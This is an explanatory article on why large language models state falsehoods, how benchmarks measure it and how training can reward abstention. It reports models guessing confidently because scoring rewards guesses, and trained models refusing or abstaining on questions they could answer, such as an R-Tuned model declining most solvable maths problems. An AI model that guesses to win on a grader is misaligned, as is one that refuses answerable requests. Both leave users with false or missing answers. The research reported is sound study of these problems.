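# Factual reliability of large language models: why they err, how it is measured, and whether teams of agents can check one another

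## What "factual" and "trustworthy" mean, and who called the problem far from solved

In artificial intelligence research, factuality is the degree to which a system avoids stating falsehoods. Researchers mostly use the term for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. In the process, the weights come to store a good deal of information about the world. A model asked for the capital of Peru will normally answer "Lima" without looking anything up. Researchers call what a model can state from its weights alone its parametric knowledge.

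The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) describes a model's recall as reconstructive memory, meaning that the model rebuilds an item from scattered bits of information each time, whereas a database fetches it from a fixed store. A model can also work from text it is given. A user can paste in a document, or the surrounding software can run a search and give the model the results before it answers, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation. A statement has grounding when the document or cited source supports it.

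When neither memory nor documents contain the answer, the model can abstain, which means declining to answer or replying "I don't know". A system that abstained on every question would be perfectly factual, because it would never state a falsehood, but it would also be useless. So researchers also report accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly.

To abstain in the right places, a model needs some signal of when it is likely to be wrong. Its confidence can provide that signal if it is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that if a model is perfectly calibrated, 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. They measured confidence by asking the model for a percentage, and separately by asking it the same question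 100 times and counting how often the most common answer came back.

### False answers and ungrounded answers

An answer can be false or ungrounded without being both. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the Olympics. Suppose a model's training text stops in September 2023, and in December 2024 someone asks it when the latest Summer Olympics took place. If it answers that Tokyo held them in 2021, the answer is false, because Paris had held the Games that summer, but it agrees with the training text. Now suppose a model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars, and is asked where they took place according to the document. If it answers "Paris", the answer is true, but the document doesn't support it.

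Whether the Tokyo answer or the Paris answer counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements, which would include the Tokyo answer but not the Paris answer. Bang and colleagues define them as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text it is given, so the Paris answer counts and the Tokyo answer is merely out of date. They also count pure invention, such as a description of the book collection of a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. Wei and colleagues include both false outputs and answers that no evidence substantiates, so both answers could qualify. For general discussion, it is most convenient to use the word broadly, for any plausible statement that is false or has no support in the model's sources, though individual benchmarks usually define it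 more narrowly.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to 2019 work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the original document did not support, even a true one. Later, as models began answering questions from memory without a source document, the meaning shifted towards factual error. Surveys have tried to keep the two senses apart. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), for instance, separates "factuality hallucination", a conflict with world knowledge, from "faithfulness hallucination", a departure from the prompt or the supplied text. But other schemes divide hallucinations differently, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the overlap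 between schemes as a sign that researchers have not yet settled their categories.

Liu and colleagues propose that anyone measuring hallucination should first specify three things: a reference world, which is whatever counts as true for the test, such as a document, a database or the real world; how much of that world the model can access; and a conflict policy, which decides which source takes precedence when two conflict. Given a reference world $W$ and a policy $P$, a truth function $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ takes an input $x$ and a claim $c$ and returns true, false or unknown. If $C(y)$ is the set of claims in an answer $y$, then $y$ contains a hallucination exactly when $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ is false for at least one $c$ in $C(y)$.

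A single false claim makes a whole answer a hallucination, so long answers are at a disadvantage unless the tester counts claim by claim. Claims marked "unknown" do not count as hallucinations. In one of Liu and colleagues' worked examples, a model is asked about Freedonia, the invented country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. It names the capital and adds that two million people live there. A retrieved document explains that the country is fictional and has no real capital. Liu and colleagues mark the capital as false and the population as unknown, so only the capital makes the answer a hallucination. A benchmark that counts every unsupported claim would count both, so hallucination rates can differ a great deal between benchmarks even for the same model.

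The distinction also affects the remedy. Bang and colleagues point out that abstention prevents hallucinated content but adds no knowledge, while supplying documents can correct a model whose knowledge is out of date. A model that declined to name the latest host city would avoid wrongly answering Tokyo, but it would need a search or newer training text to answer Paris.

### The AAAI panel's chapter

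The judgement that factuality is "far from solved" comes from the AAAI's report on the future of AI research, published in March 2025. According to Smith's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 experienced researchers led by Francesca Rossi, then the association's outgoing president, worked on it from summer 2024 to spring 2025. The report has 17 chapters, and the panel surveyed 475 AI researchers. Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, chaired the chapter on factuality and trustworthiness.

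That chapter uses the simple definition given above, that a factual system does not output false statements. Trustworthiness is broader. It also requires understandability (a person can follow how the system reached its output), robustness (the outputs shift little when the training data change slightly) and respect for human values. The panel called improving factuality and trustworthiness the largest single topic of AI research at the time, and added that most scientists were pessimistic about solving either soon.

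Much of the chapter lists remedies. The main one was still fine-tuning, which means further training on narrower material, such as documents from one professional domain. Modern fine-tuning includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. This takes thousands of people, and the panel regarded their cost as a major bottleneck. Retrieval-augmented generation came next, with a warning that it is only as good as what the search finds. A system that searches the whole web can pick up mistakes and even satirical stories. An answer that accurately repeats a satirical story is grounded but false, the reverse of the Paris answer.

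The panel grouped external tools (calculators, factual databases such as citation indexes, and formal reasoning systems) with retrieval. In a newer variant, which Amazon Web Services was already offering, developers write rules that any acceptable answer must obey, and software rejects answers that break them. The chapter also covers chain-of-thought prompting, in which a series of prompts breaks a question into smaller steps, often including one where the model checks its tentative conclusions for hallucinations. The last method listed for factuality is better training data, some of it synthetic. For trustworthiness, the panel added methods including simpler models that people can understand and training under small deliberate disturbances.

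The evidence for "far from solved" is more limited than the phrase might suggest. It comes from one benchmark, SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions with a single agreed answer each. AAAI wrote that, as of December 2024, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The chapter mistakenly credits the test to Google. Wei and colleagues made it at OpenAI, and Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) attribute it to OpenAI in *SimpleQA Verified*.

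The claim holds up. In Wei and colleagues' results, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 42.7% of the questions right and 48.1% wrong, and left the rest unanswered. The 48.1% is the better measure of factuality as the panel defined it, because a model that leaves a question unanswered has stated nothing false. The results show that models often give a wrong answer when they could have abstained. But SimpleQA includes only questions to which at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong, so the results are a bad guide to how often models get everyday questions wrong.

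In the survey of the field, around 60% of respondents disagreed that either factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved, and 59% agreed that trustworthiness, as currently formulated, is ill-defined. The questionnaire listed six approaches to improving factuality. New neural network architectures had the most support, with 73% rating more research on them important or very important, followed by external fact-checking tools at 70%. The others were reinforcement, better data quality, data curation and synthetic training. Some respondents objected to the framing of "solving" these problems and wanted the work to focus on risk and mitigation.

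Two thirds of the 475 respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment, so the sample leans away from the companies that build the largest models. Respondents also seem to have been able to pick their topics. Slightly over 55% chose to answer the questions on reasoning, but the factuality chapter gives no such figure for its own questions. The 60% is probably best read as the mood among interested academics in the winter of 2024–25, not as a strict forecast.

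### Kautz's prediction

In an email quoted in Gizmodo's article on the report, *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, Kautz predicted that the next stage in improving trustworthiness would be to replace individual AI agents with "cooperating teams of agents" that continually fact-check one another and "try to keep each other honest". An agent here is a language model with a role, and often with tools such as web search, that acts over several steps. The chapter itself does not discuss such teams. The closest it comes is the chain-of-thought step in which a single model reviews its own conclusions.

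Kautz offered this as a belief. In the quoted passage, he cites no experiment and leaves open how many agents a team needs, whether they should be copies of one model or different models, and who decides when they disagree. The idea is familiar from newspapers and laboratories, where a second reader catches what the first one missed because the second tends to make different mistakes. Language models learn from much the same text, so whether their mistakes differ enough has to be tested.

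The AAAI report has a separate chapter on agents, chaired by Virginia Dignum of Umeå University and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, but its main takeaways concern collaboration, negotiation and ethical alignment, and don't mention fact-checking. According to the chapter, research on systems of several agents boomed from the mid-1990s until between 2010 and 2015, producing many scientific results but few applications. Survey respondents were more hopeful about teams built from language models. 69% saw potential for them in collaborative problem-solving, though around 59% named the lack of interpretability as a challenge.

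Kautz also wrote in the same email that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best current systems because perception runs a year or two behind the technology. This is consistent with the chapter, since a system can be much better than its reputation and still state falsehoods. If Kautz is right, some of the 60% of survey respondents who doubted an early solution may have been thinking of the models of 2023.

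The panel has since returned to the subject. Smith (2026), in *AAAI presidential panel*, announced a video discussion of factuality and trustworthiness on 14 July 2026, with Kautz, Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington and Kush Varshney of IBM, moderated by Rossi. The conversation may be older, because Underline (2025), a website that hosts recorded lectures, lists a webinar on the same topic in the same series under 17 November 2025. The advertised topics are close to those of the 2025 chapter. The announcement describes preventing false outputs as AI's toughest remaining problem and lists fine-tuning, retrieval, verification of outputs and simpler models as remedies, but not teams of agents. It does not mention whether any of the panellists had changed their minds.

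The complaint had shifted somewhat by May 2026, when Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reported that AI tools might be hallucinating less, but that the remaining false answers sounded convincing and were harder for users to catch. Does the March 2025 verdict still hold for models far more capable than those of December 2024? And would teams of the kind Kautz described catch false statements that a single model misses?

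## Why training leads models to guess

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they fit it to a very large body of text to produce a base model, which continues any passage the way similar passages tend to continue. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant. Much of that work is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

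Both stages encourage guessing, according to Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. They argued this in September 2025 in the research paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026.

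Their running example is Kalai's own birthday. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the date three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It could have replied "I don't know", but it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are wrong, because Kalai was born in autumn.

### Why a base model makes errors

Models repeat mistakes in their training text, but the proof in OpenAI's paper shows that errors arise even when that text contains none. The proof compares writing a valid statement with recognising one. Recognition is a yes-or-no problem, and researchers have known for decades why programs fail at such problems. Kalai and his co-authors show that a calibrated model which rarely wrote falsehoods would also have to be good at recognising them. A calibrated model must therefore write some falsehoods when it has no way to tell them from valid statements.

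Let $\mathcal{X}$ be a finite set of plausible texts, split into a set of errors $\mathcal{E}$ and a set of valid texts $\mathcal{V}$, with sizes $|\mathcal{E}|$ and $|\mathcal{V}|$. Training text follows a probability distribution $p$ that never produces an error. The base model has its own distribution, $\hat{p}$, and its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the probability that a text drawn from $\hat{p}$ is in $\mathcal{E}$.

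The recognition test, named Is-It-Valid, draws half its items from $p$ and picks the other half at random from $\mathcal{E}$. A language model can take this test without any further training. If it gives an item a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, that counts as answering "valid", and otherwise as answering "error". Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of items it gets wrong. Then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta .$$

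The last term measures miscalibration. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, then $\delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})|$. This is the gap between how often the model produces texts from $\mathcal{A}$ and how often such texts occur in the training distribution.

The proof covers the two ways of failing the test. If the model mistakes an error for a valid text, it must write that error with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The error makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the writing error as to the recognition error. If the model mistakes valid texts for errors, it does so because it gives each of them a low probability. A calibrated model writes low-probability texts about as often, in total, as they occur in the training distribution. Valid texts can account for at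 most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that total, since each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rest must be errors.

For example, suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday. $\mathcal{X}$ contains 365 dates, one right and 364 wrong, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classes every date as an error and is wrong only about the true one. But the true date makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No date exceeds the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365. Both round to 99.7%.

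### Facts that appear only once

Across a whole population, a model will have seen some birthdays and not others. A further theorem covers "arbitrary facts" of this sort, where no pattern would let anyone work out the answer. Its central quantity is the singleton rate,

$$\text{sr} = \frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of questions that get an answer exactly once among them. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, while a less famous person's may appear only in an obituary. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the theorem suggests that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

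The theorem uses singletons to estimate how many facts the training text left out altogether. It does not require models to forget what they have seen only once. The method goes back to Alan Turing. As the supplement to the *Nature* article explains, the share of a sample that occurs exactly once estimates the probability that the next example will be new. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about a fifth. Even a model that has memorised every birthday in its training text will be asked about people who were not in it, and a calibrated base model will guess their birthdays.

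The full statement has correction terms. With probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} ,$$

where $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The corrections matter for small samples. With a singleton rate of 20% and $\delta$ at zero, a hundred million training examples give a minimum error rate of about 18%. A million give less than 8%, and ten thousand give no guarantee at all. In the other direction, the paper proves that some calibrated algorithm gets its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so there is little room for a stronger bound of this kind.

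This account fits real models better for some facts than for others. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, as expected for facts that appear often in the training data. Kalai and colleagues also report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the link between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. References to books and articles fit less well. Publications tend to be listed in many places, such as home pages, CVs and journal sites, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because models store titles less reliably than a database built from the same text would.

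Poor models are a separate source of error in the theory. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts at counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which has one. The model receives words in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as individual letters, which makes counting letters difficult even when no fact is missing. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. The singleton rate therefore accounts for only some of a base model's errors, and a low rate does not guarantee accuracy.

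### Why this does not make hallucination inevitable

The bound is informative only when $\delta$ is small. This requirement is much weaker than calibration in the usual sense, since $\delta$ compares two totals at a single threshold. A model that gave every text the same probability would meet it.

Base models are likely to pass as well, because pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each training text. If a model wrote its high-probability texts too often or too rarely overall, scaling all those probabilities up or down would reduce the penalty, so training should correct the error. The paper reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

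If the birthday model has a 366th option, "I don't know", and always chooses it, it never states a falsehood. But if the training text always supplies the date, the model puts all its probability on a reply that the training distribution never produces, and $\delta$ rises to 1. The bound then drops below zero and rules nothing out. This leads to the conclusion in the *Nature* version that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated. Calibration here is measured by $\delta$, which is high because the model has stopped imitating its training text. The model's stated confidence can still match how often it is right.

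OpenAI's "Why Language Models Hallucinate" therefore says that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. It gives the counterexample of a system that uses a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would never hallucinate, but it would be of limited use as an assistant.

Some theorems do show that hallucination is unavoidable, but they use different definitions of it. *Hallucination is Inevitable*, a 2024 paper by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, treats the right answers as a mathematical function and counts any departure from that function as a hallucination. It uses the theory of computation to prove that, for any model a computer can run, one can construct a function that the model fails to match. The proof does not depend on training data, calibration or rare facts. But under this definition, "I don't know"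 counts as a hallucination whenever the function supplies an answer. The theorem therefore shows that no model can answer every possible question correctly, but it does not rule out a model that never states a falsehood.

Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which has a similarly strong title, proved an earlier version of the singleton bound that left out questions and abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that truth has no role in that framework either, because a "fact" is any statement that the source of training documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. Other theorists, including Kleinberg and Mullainathan, have proved a trade-off between validity and breadth, in which a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements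 or miss part of the valid range. None of these results rules out training a model to abstain when it doesn't know.

### How grading rewards a guess

According to OpenAI's paper, models still guess after post-training, even though post-training can remove the guesses, because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a candidate answer with a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.1$ points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, even if it is only one in 365.

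Suppose two models take a 1,000-question test and both know 600 of the answers. One abstains on the remaining 400 questions, while the other guesses and gets a tenth of them right. The guesser scores 640 and the abstainer 600, so the guesser ranks higher on a leaderboard even though it made 360 false statements and the abstainer made none.

Kalai and his co-authors checked ten influential benchmarks for this kind of scoring. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench (a test of software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions). The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. An abstention may get 3 or 4 for failing to help, while a fair reply containing some hallucinations gets 5 or 6. The paper concludes that adding a few hallucination benchmarks will not change much while the main ones reward guessing over admitting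 uncertainty.

The survey of scoring rules is good evidence of an incentive to guess, but weaker evidence that this incentive causes the hallucinations people see in products. Developers choose data, methods and model versions partly by benchmark scores, so the incentive plausibly contributes, but the survey cannot measure how much.

### Charging for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to charge for mistakes and announce the charge in advance. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if more than $t$ confident, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, its expected score from answering is

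$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{q-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$.

At $t = 0.5$ a mistake costs 1 point, and at $t = 0.9$ it costs 9. (For $t = 0.75$ the 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2, apparently a slip, since the formula gives 3, and the *Nature* version uses 3.) The expected scores for three levels of confidence are:

| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong scoring ($t = 0$) | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.9$ |
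|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.10 | −0.80 | −8.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.50 |

A model that is 60% sure should answer under the middle rule and abstain under the strict one. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, which raises the expected score under ordinary scoring, loses points on average under both rules.

Exams have long penalised wrong answers, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and his co-authors add that the question should state the threshold, so that a model given the threshold can adjust to any penalty. Otherwise, each choice of penalty favours a different model. They also want the rule built into the benchmarks that developers already compete on.

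Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models of the time, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA. They tested a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, in Gemini's case from 71% to 61%, so a developer judging by accuracy would reject it. When the questions included a stated penalty of 1 point, the safeguard raised all four models' scores, with Gemini's going from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

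The safeguard also gave slightly better results when the model was told that mistakes carried no penalty. But in that test the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the result doesn't show that abstaining no longer lowers the score. Stating the scoring rule did change behaviour as expected. GPT-5-mini, for instance, got 16.0% right when the question included no scoring rule and 21.8% when told to make its best guess.

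But the models followed the rule poorly. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. Telling a model the penalty for a mistake is not enough if the model overestimates its chance of being right.

### What reinforcement learning does to abstention

Training experiments test the incentive argument more directly, because researchers can change the reward and observe the effect. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models on competition mathematics and rewarded only correct answers. They then gave the models problems with no determinable answer and told them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know. Training had cut refusal rates by more than 80% in some cases. On two of the three sets of unanswerable questions,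 no model refused more than 8% of the time after training.

In one of their examples, someone erases one of a set of consecutive numbers on a blackboard. The original problem said that the numbers started with 1, but the altered version leaves that out, so the erased number can no longer be determined. The conventionally trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for refusing them. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 1% to 73% on their own test of unanswerable mathematics, and from 1% to 94% on a set of unanswerable factual questions. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, barely improved on the mathematics. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by five percentage points or less, but the three Qwen models lost seven to ten points on one set of competition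 problems.

The 94% figure should be treated with some caution. The factual set contains questions such as where all aliens are located, and all five tests of answerable questions were mathematical, so a model that had learned to refuse ordinary factual questions too readily would have scored just as well on these tests. Models also earned no reward for abstaining on a solvable problem, so they learned to spot defective questions more than to recognise the limits of their own knowledge.

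Refusals also drop in larger models and under other laboratories' training methods. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models from mid-2025 on 20 datasets of questions that call for abstention, including questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, and larger models were hardly better than small ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models carry an internal signal of whether a problem is solvable but often don't abstain when it indicates that the problem is unsolvable. If so, the problem lies partly in what training rewards them for saying.

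### Rewarding "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward schemes on the same models. The binary scheme gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The three-way scheme, which is the confidence-target rule with $t = 0.5$, gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

The training method, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If a group contains one false answer and one "I don't know", the binary scheme gives both −1, so neither is above average and training does not favour abstaining. The three-way scheme gives the abstention a higher reward than the false answer. If the group also contains a correct answer, that answer gets the highest reward, and training pushes the model towards answering.

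They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two small open models, on questions from one benchmark, CRAG, and tested them on CRAG and three others. These are the averages for Llama when it had retrieved documents to work from:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

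The binary reward produced the most accurate model and almost eliminated abstention, as expected from the incentive argument. The model trained with the three-way reward was about 8 points less accurate, but its error rate was 29 points lower. Without retrieved documents, its accuracy was 31.0%, about the same as before training, but its share of wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%. On hard CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained on 84.5% and got the rest wrong.

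Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. With a reward of $a$, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds $(1+a)/2$, so their settings of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. On CRAG, as the threshold rose, the share of wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, and accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.6% to 50.5%. The first increase in the threshold lowered errors by 7.5 points and accuracy by 1.1, while the second lowered errors by 3.6 points and accuracy by 6.1.

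They judged the neutral setting the best, but their main score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and ignores abstentions, which is the same rule that setting trains for. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, as it does at $t = 0.75$, the model with the higher abstention reward would score higher, so the right setting depends on how serious a mistake is.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026) makes a related criticism, that training with a fixed penalty builds in a single threshold. Another method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty. The paper proposes RLEC, which allows fine control of the confidence target without an external decision system, and reports competitive calibration with general abilities largely intact. This is closer to what Kalai and his co-authors asked for, since a model for medical questions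 should not need the same threshold as one for pub quizzes.

Researchers have also tried adjusting the reward during training. For agents that search the web, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the reward for abstaining according to the difficulty of the question and the current state of training. Abstaining earns less on questions the model can probably answer, so that the model doesn't learn to give up early. Other methods base the reward on the model's confidence. *KARL* (2026) describes ConfClip, which rewards confident correct answers and penalises confident wrong ones, but notes that methods of this type often leave hallucination rates high because they include no explicit way to abstain.

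Too much abstention remains a problem. *KARL* reports that even methods that explicitly reward abstention cause needless refusals and lower accuracy. However, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that moderate rewards for abstaining can cut wrong answers significantly without severe losses, particularly in larger models. In an extreme case from the TruthRL comparisons, Llama abstained on 91.3% of grade-school mathematics problems after R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong before the training. Without that training, Llama solved 83.0% of the problems. The TruthRL model abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

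One objection to this programme is that users want answers and would not tolerate a model that abstains as often as these experiments suggest. On this view, a company whose assistant said "I don't know" to a third of users' questions would lose them to a competitor whose assistant guessed. Kalai and colleagues concede part of this, since users rarely state a confidence threshold and a benchmark that states one is therefore less like ordinary use.

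Still, the rule doesn't require a high threshold everywhere. A wrong guess at an acronym does little harm, while a wrong figure for the capacity of a lift could do a lot, and someone who wants a best guess can ask for one. A model can also express doubt without simply refusing to answer. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a useful and truthful answer about Kalai's birthday. These points seem right, but they don't settle how many abstentions users would accept. The TruthRL experiments used other language models as judges, so they provide no evidence of what users would accept.

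R-Tuning and similar methods, which train a model to abstain, need a list of questions beyond the model's knowledge. Researchers usually compile one by sampling the model's answers. In the TruthRL experiments, a question went on the list if 256 attempts produced no correct answer. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, checked a version with a stricter test of knowledge, which lists any question the model fails to answer correctly every time. They used Pythia, a model whose pretraining text is public, and searched that text for the answers. Of the questions classed as unanswerable, 94.7% had an answer in the text. The exact figure is uncertain because another language model judged whether each document was relevant, and it agreed with human annotators 82.8% of the time. But a model trained to abstain on such a list would learn to say "I don't know" about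 many facts that its training text contained.

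## Why models fail to recall facts they have stored

Kusuma and colleagues found that a model can fail on a question even though its training text contained the answer. Training may not have stored the fact in the model's weights, or the weights may hold the fact but the question doesn't bring it out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, call the first an encoding failure and the second a recall failure. Most benchmarks don't distinguish the two, but the remedies differ. A larger model or more training text may fix an encoding failure, while a recall failure calls for better use of what the model already holds.

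### How WikiProfile tests storage and recall

To tell the two apart, Calderon and his co-authors, most of them at Google Research, built a benchmark called WikiProfile. They began with 10,000 summaries of Wikipedia pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, picked out names, dates and other items that the preceding text narrowed down to one answer, leaving out any that were easy to guess or likely to change. It then wrote questions about 5,000 of these items and used Google Search to look for other possible answers. The researchers dropped a fact if any question about it was ambiguous, and checked by hand the facts that four leading models had all failed on. The final benchmark contains 2,150 facts.

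Each fact has ten questions. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Two questions test encoding by giving the model the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and asking it either to continue the text or to answer a question about the bassist. Four more questions omit the article. Two differently worded questions ask who the bassist was (direct questions), and two ask which band Paterson formed (reverse questions). The last four are multiple-choice versions of the direct and reverse questions.

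Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking, where they wrote out intermediate text before the final answer, and eight times without it. This produced about 4.5 million responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the responses, and a second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample.

If a model gives $c_q$ correct and $i_q$ incorrect responses to question $q$, its grade is

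$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}.$$

A model encodes a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions, without thinking. It knows the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four of the questions that come without the article or answer options. Thinking is not allowed in the encoding test because a model could use it to work out an answer that it had not stored. These definitions sort the facts into five profiles:

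| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

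Gemini 3 Pro encodes 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encodes 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro fails to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 fails to recall 34%. Thinking reduces these failures to 11% and 12%, respectively. Recall failures therefore make up most of the errors that remain, about 87% for Gemini 3 Pro.

In most of these failures, the model states something false. Fewer than 5% of responses were partial answers or non-attempts, but the prompts asked only for the answer, which left models little room to express doubt.

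In Google's open Gemma models, greater size seems to improve both the storage of facts and access to them. Encoding failures fall from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, and the share of encoded facts that the model directly recalls rises from about 6% to about 47%. Calderon and colleagues conclude from these models that size improves storage more than access. Recall failures do rise with size, but some of that rise is automatic, because a model that has stored more facts has more that it can fail to recall.

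The gap between encoding and knowledge also depends on how the two are defined. A model needs one success out of two to count as encoding a fact, but four out of four to count as knowing it. Of the facts it encodes, GPT-5 passes both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. Someone who asks in just one direction will see fewer failures than the headline figures show. The broad pattern holds under stricter grading, since the leading models still encode nearly all the facts even when they have to be right at least 99% of the time.

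The researchers also infer encoding from behaviour. A model may complete the article correctly by working out the answer from the hundred or so words before it, or fail even though it has stored the fact in a form that neither test detects. The researchers chose a behavioural test partly because outsiders cannot inspect the weights of most leading models.

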